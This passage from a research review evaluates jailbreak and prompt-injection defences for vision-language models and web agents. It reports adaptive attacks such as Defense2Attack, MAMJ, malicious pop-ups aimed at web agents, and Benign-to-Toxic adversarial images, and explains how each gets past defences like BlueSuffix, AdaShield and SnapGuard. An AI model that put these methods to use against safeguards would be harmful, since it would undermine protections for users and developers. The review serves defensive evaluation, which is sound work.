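A stronger test would treat BlueSuffix and LLaVA as one system and let the attacker learn from the final answers over many attempts. This attack would need no gradients, so the diffusion model and GPT-4o would not stop it, though they would make each attempt slow and fairly expensive. The Purple Problem gives some reason to expect BlueSuffix to do worse on this test, since paraphrasing also looked nearly perfect until Kim and colleagues designed an attack specifically for it. BlueSuffix's rewriter may be harder to fool because it checks for hidden risks as well as rewording the question, but it still has to read the attacker's text, which can influence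 what it does.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks may bypass BlueSuffix. A limited search of preprints found no adaptive test of it by outside researchers.

### Twelve text defences

For text models, outside researchers have run such tests on a large scale. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work from four kinds: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes, and an online competition with more than 500 participants. They also checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely exploited flaws in the automatic scoring.

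Most of the 12 defences had originally reported ASRs near zero. The results under adaptive attack were:

| How the defence works | Defence | ASR under automated adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95 |
| Adds an optimised safety prompt | RPO | 96–98 |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100 |
| Trains the model on attacks | StruQ | 100 |
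| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
| Screens text with a classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90 |
| Screens text with a classifier | PIGuard | 71 |
| Relies on a hidden check | MELON | 76–95 |
| Relies on a hidden check | Data Sentinel | beaten in every case |

Nasr and colleagues report that ready-made attacks against MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark of agent tasks. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

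The table shouldn't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's test and the tests differ. PIGuard's 71% may mean that it is somewhat stronger than the other classifiers, or only that the search worked less well against it. People did better than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of cases on a subset of the tasks, while the competition's participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with many people, but real attacks can also come from many people.

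Nasr and colleagues say that they tuned existing attack methods to each defence and gave them more computing power. This makes the results more worrying for developers, who could have run similar attacks themselves. It also limits what a good result can show, because a failed attack, as they put it, means only that the test did not prove the defence broken.

### How far the text results carry over

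Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten deal with prompt injection. Both jailbreak defences failed almost completely, but two is a small sample for judging defences in this field.

The similarities in design are a better reason to take the results seriously. AdaShield adds a warning to the prompt, much as RPO adds an optimised safety prompt. VLGuard teaches a model from a fixed set of examples, and BlueSuffix's suffix writer learned from a fixed set of BAP prompts. Nasr and colleagues found that defences trained on fixed attacks did not hold up against new ones, and note that researchers had already learned this with image classifiers.

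Images probably make defence harder. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, since changing one word can have large and unpredictable effects, and they describe the equivalent attacks on images as more reliable. An attacker with access to an open VLM can attack through both text and images. ASTRA's adaptive test is consistent with this, since it raised the ASR on Qwen2-VL almost to its undefended level.

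SafeMLLM is the main exception. Nasr and colleagues say that training has produced meaningful robustness in image classifiers when it searches for new attacks against the current model at every step. SafeMLLM does this, and it also kept the ASR at 6% or below when its developers attacked the finished model with full access. The failure of Circuit Breakers is therefore weak evidence against it. But Nasr and colleagues add that the robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in training. SafeMLLM trains against vectors that push for an affirmative opening, so its protection may not extend to every other goal.

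SafePTR and DTR do not closely resemble any of the 12 defences. They intervene in the model's computations as it reads the input, so we can infer little from the text results about how well they would hold up. Most of the 12 defences also started with near-zero ASR against ready-made attacks, so it is safest to assume that we can learn almost nothing from such a result about how a defence would perform against an adaptive attack.

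### Stronger attacks on images

*Defense-to-Attack* (Zhao, Zheng and Ma, 2025), a later paper by three of BlueSuffix's developers, reports that adding weak defensive wording to a harmful request can make it more likely to succeed. Their attack, Defense2Attack, had an ASR on MM-SafetyBench of 82.1% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 79.9% on MiniGPT-4 and 77.2% on InstructBLIP. BAP reached 58% to 62% on the same models, even though it had up to five attempts per request and Defense2Attack had one. Defense2Attack succeeded about half the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using images made on other models.

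The advantage was much smaller on RedTeam-2K, whose questions were not used to train the attack. On LLaVA, Defense2Attack had an ASR of 82.6%, compared with 80.2% for BAP. According to the paper's text, Defense2Attack beat VAA on every model, but in the results its ASR for MiniGPT-4 on Harmful Instructions is 22.5%, well below VAA's 47.5%. The 22.5% figure may be a misprint.

None of these experiments included a defence, so they don't test BlueSuffix. They are relevant to its rewriter's problem with financial advice, where the added warnings sometimes strengthened an attack. Defense2Attack suggests that this problem isn't limited to one topic, because an attacker can deliberately exploit cautious language. The obvious next experiment is to run Defense2Attack against BlueSuffix, and the researchers who built both are best placed to do it.

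In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) present MAMJ, an attacker that improves with practice over many requests. They trained it against GPT-4o with no added defence, then tested it on GPT-4o with AdaShield, with VLMGuard-R1 (the rewriter that reads the image), and with two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard. In the tests with a guard model, an attack counted as successful only if the answer also got past the guard.

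The table compares the ASRs, in per cent, of MAMJ and IDEATOR on MM-SafetyBench. IDEATOR is an older attack that revises each request after a refusal but doesn't learn from one request to the next.

| Defence on GPT-4o | IDEATOR | MAMJ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 82.0 |
| AdaShield | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.1 | 54.2 |
| LlavaGuard | 49.6 | 64.2 |

All four defences helped, but about half or more of MAMJ's attacks still succeeded against each of them. In the same experiments, FigStep, a ready-made attack, succeeded only 14.4% of the time against the same model, GPT-4o, with no defence.

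Cui and colleagues' test falls somewhere between a transferred attack and a fully adaptive one. They reused the trained attacker without tuning it to any of the defences, but it had two rounds with the defended system for each request, so it could react to a first refusal.

Cui and colleagues conclude that MAMJ's learned strategy holds up better against defences than the older attacks do, and MAMJ has the highest average ASR in every row. But it lost a larger share of its successes than IDEATOR did under each of the four defences. With AdaShield, for example, MAMJ lost 36% and IDEATOR 22%. Some of what MAMJ learned from undefended GPT-4o was evidently less useful once a defence was present. An attacker who trained it against the defended system would probably recover part of the loss.

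AdaShield's effect also varied widely by topic. It reduced MAMJ's ASR from 93.9% to 42.9% for hate speech, but only from 67.1% to 65.3% for financial advice. A general warning may help mainly when the harm is obvious.

The results deserve some caution. A language model judged the answers, although Cui and colleagues say that a second judge gave nearly the same scores. They trained and tested the attacker on MM-SafetyBench, but its ASR was also high on another benchmark, SafeBench, at 87.8%. The abstract gives 81.0% for undefended GPT-4o instead of 82.0%. The FigStep results for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro Preview are identical in all 13 topics, which is almost certainly a copying error. These problems are unlikely to overturn a finding as large as 49% to 64%.

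### A test of defences for web agents

A web agent is a model that carries out tasks on websites for a user by clicking and typing. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies pop-ups that trick such an agent into downloading a file, entering login details or granting a permission. This is prompt injection, where, unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim and has asked for nothing harmful. The study is still useful evidence on jailbreak defences because the attack reaches the model through an image and the researchers tested each defence against both fixed and adaptive attacks.

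The adaptive attacker knew in general terms how each defence worked but had no access to its weights or gradients. It could try up to ten versions of a page, with feedback after each. One type of agent saw only screenshots, while the other also had a list of the page's buttons and links. The table shows how often, in per cent, the attack achieved its final aim, first with fixed pages and then with adapted ones.

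| Defence | Agent with page elements | Agent with screenshots only |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed pages only) | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| SnapGuard | 15.9 → 80.6 | 24.3 → 78.3 |
| DeAction | 70.4 → 74.1 | 60.9 → 88.3 |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9 → 95.2 | 36.9 → 69.8 |
| All others | 87.0–93.7 → 92.0–97.4 | 91.5–98.7 → 95.9–99.3 |

The paper's main result is an average success rate of about 92% for adaptive attacks on each type of agent. This is weak evidence about the effect of adaptation, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. SnapGuard shows the effect more clearly. It reads only the screenshot, and nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which the fixed pages happened to trigger. Once the attacker could change the page's appearance, most of the protection disappeared.

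Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages, and the success rate of the fixed attack fell from about 90% to zero. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups of the same design rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the agent that saw only screenshots, and to 76.7% for the other agent. The detector seems to have learned to recognise the pop-ups themselves instead of what made some of them malicious. The attack success rate alone would not have revealed this problem. The attack pages were also not adapted to the retrained detector, so a new round of adaptation might have raised the success rate again.

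### Attacks that do not aim for "Sure"

SafeDecoding and SafeMLLM both concentrate on the affirmative opening, which gives an attacker who knows this a good reason to pick another target.

VAA was already an attack of that kind, since it trains an image on toxic text rather than on an affirmative reply. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* that such an image is less effective when a harmful request is politely worded, as most requests in the standard test sets are, because it is trained to make the model continue text that is already toxic. They instead train an image to make the model produce toxic words after harmless text. The table gives ASRs in per cent on undefended models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

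| Test set | Image | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Clean | 14.3 | 9.2 |
| AdvBench | Toxic text only, as in VAA | 48.3 | 15.9 |
| AdvBench | Benign-to-Toxic | 76.4 | 47.5 |
| StrongREJECT | Clean | 34.7 | 12.0 |
| StrongREJECT | Toxic text only, as in VAA | 43.9 | 20.8 |
| StrongREJECT | Benign-to-Toxic | 53.1 | 55.0 |

The gain on LLaVA is the most relevant to SafeMLLM. SafeMLLM's best evidence that it protects against other goals is that VAA produced only one harmful answer in 240. If VAA's approach raises the attack success rate on AdvBench by less than 7 points over a clean image, while Benign-to-Toxic raises it by 38, resisting VAA is not a very demanding test.

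It is hard to predict how SafeMLLM would do against this attack. The part of its loss that makes affirmative openings less likely would offer no direct protection, because the attack does not need the model to open that way. The part that makes refusals very likely might still be enough, as it apparently was against VAA. But the attack trains the image to bring in toxic words after harmless text at many positions, so the image could still influence the answer after the model has opened with a refusal or a description of the picture. SafeMLLM's training covers only short replies and may have done little to prevent this later influence. SafeDecoding looks more exposed because it stops adjusting the output after the second token.

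Affirmative openings are still useful to attackers. Kim and colleagues combined their image with an optimised text string, and even their new version of the string aims to make the model say "Sure". On AdvBench, the new string raised LLaVA's ASR to 69.6%, from 61.5% with an ordinary GCG string, but it made no real difference on HarmBench. A defence that blocks such openings would remove some of the text's benefit but might leave the image's effect intact.

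Kim and colleagues' main experiments include no defences. Their attack uses the same image for every request, so testing it on SafeMLLM would require optimising only one new image for each defended model. This would be a small experiment compared with those SafeMLLM's developers have already run.
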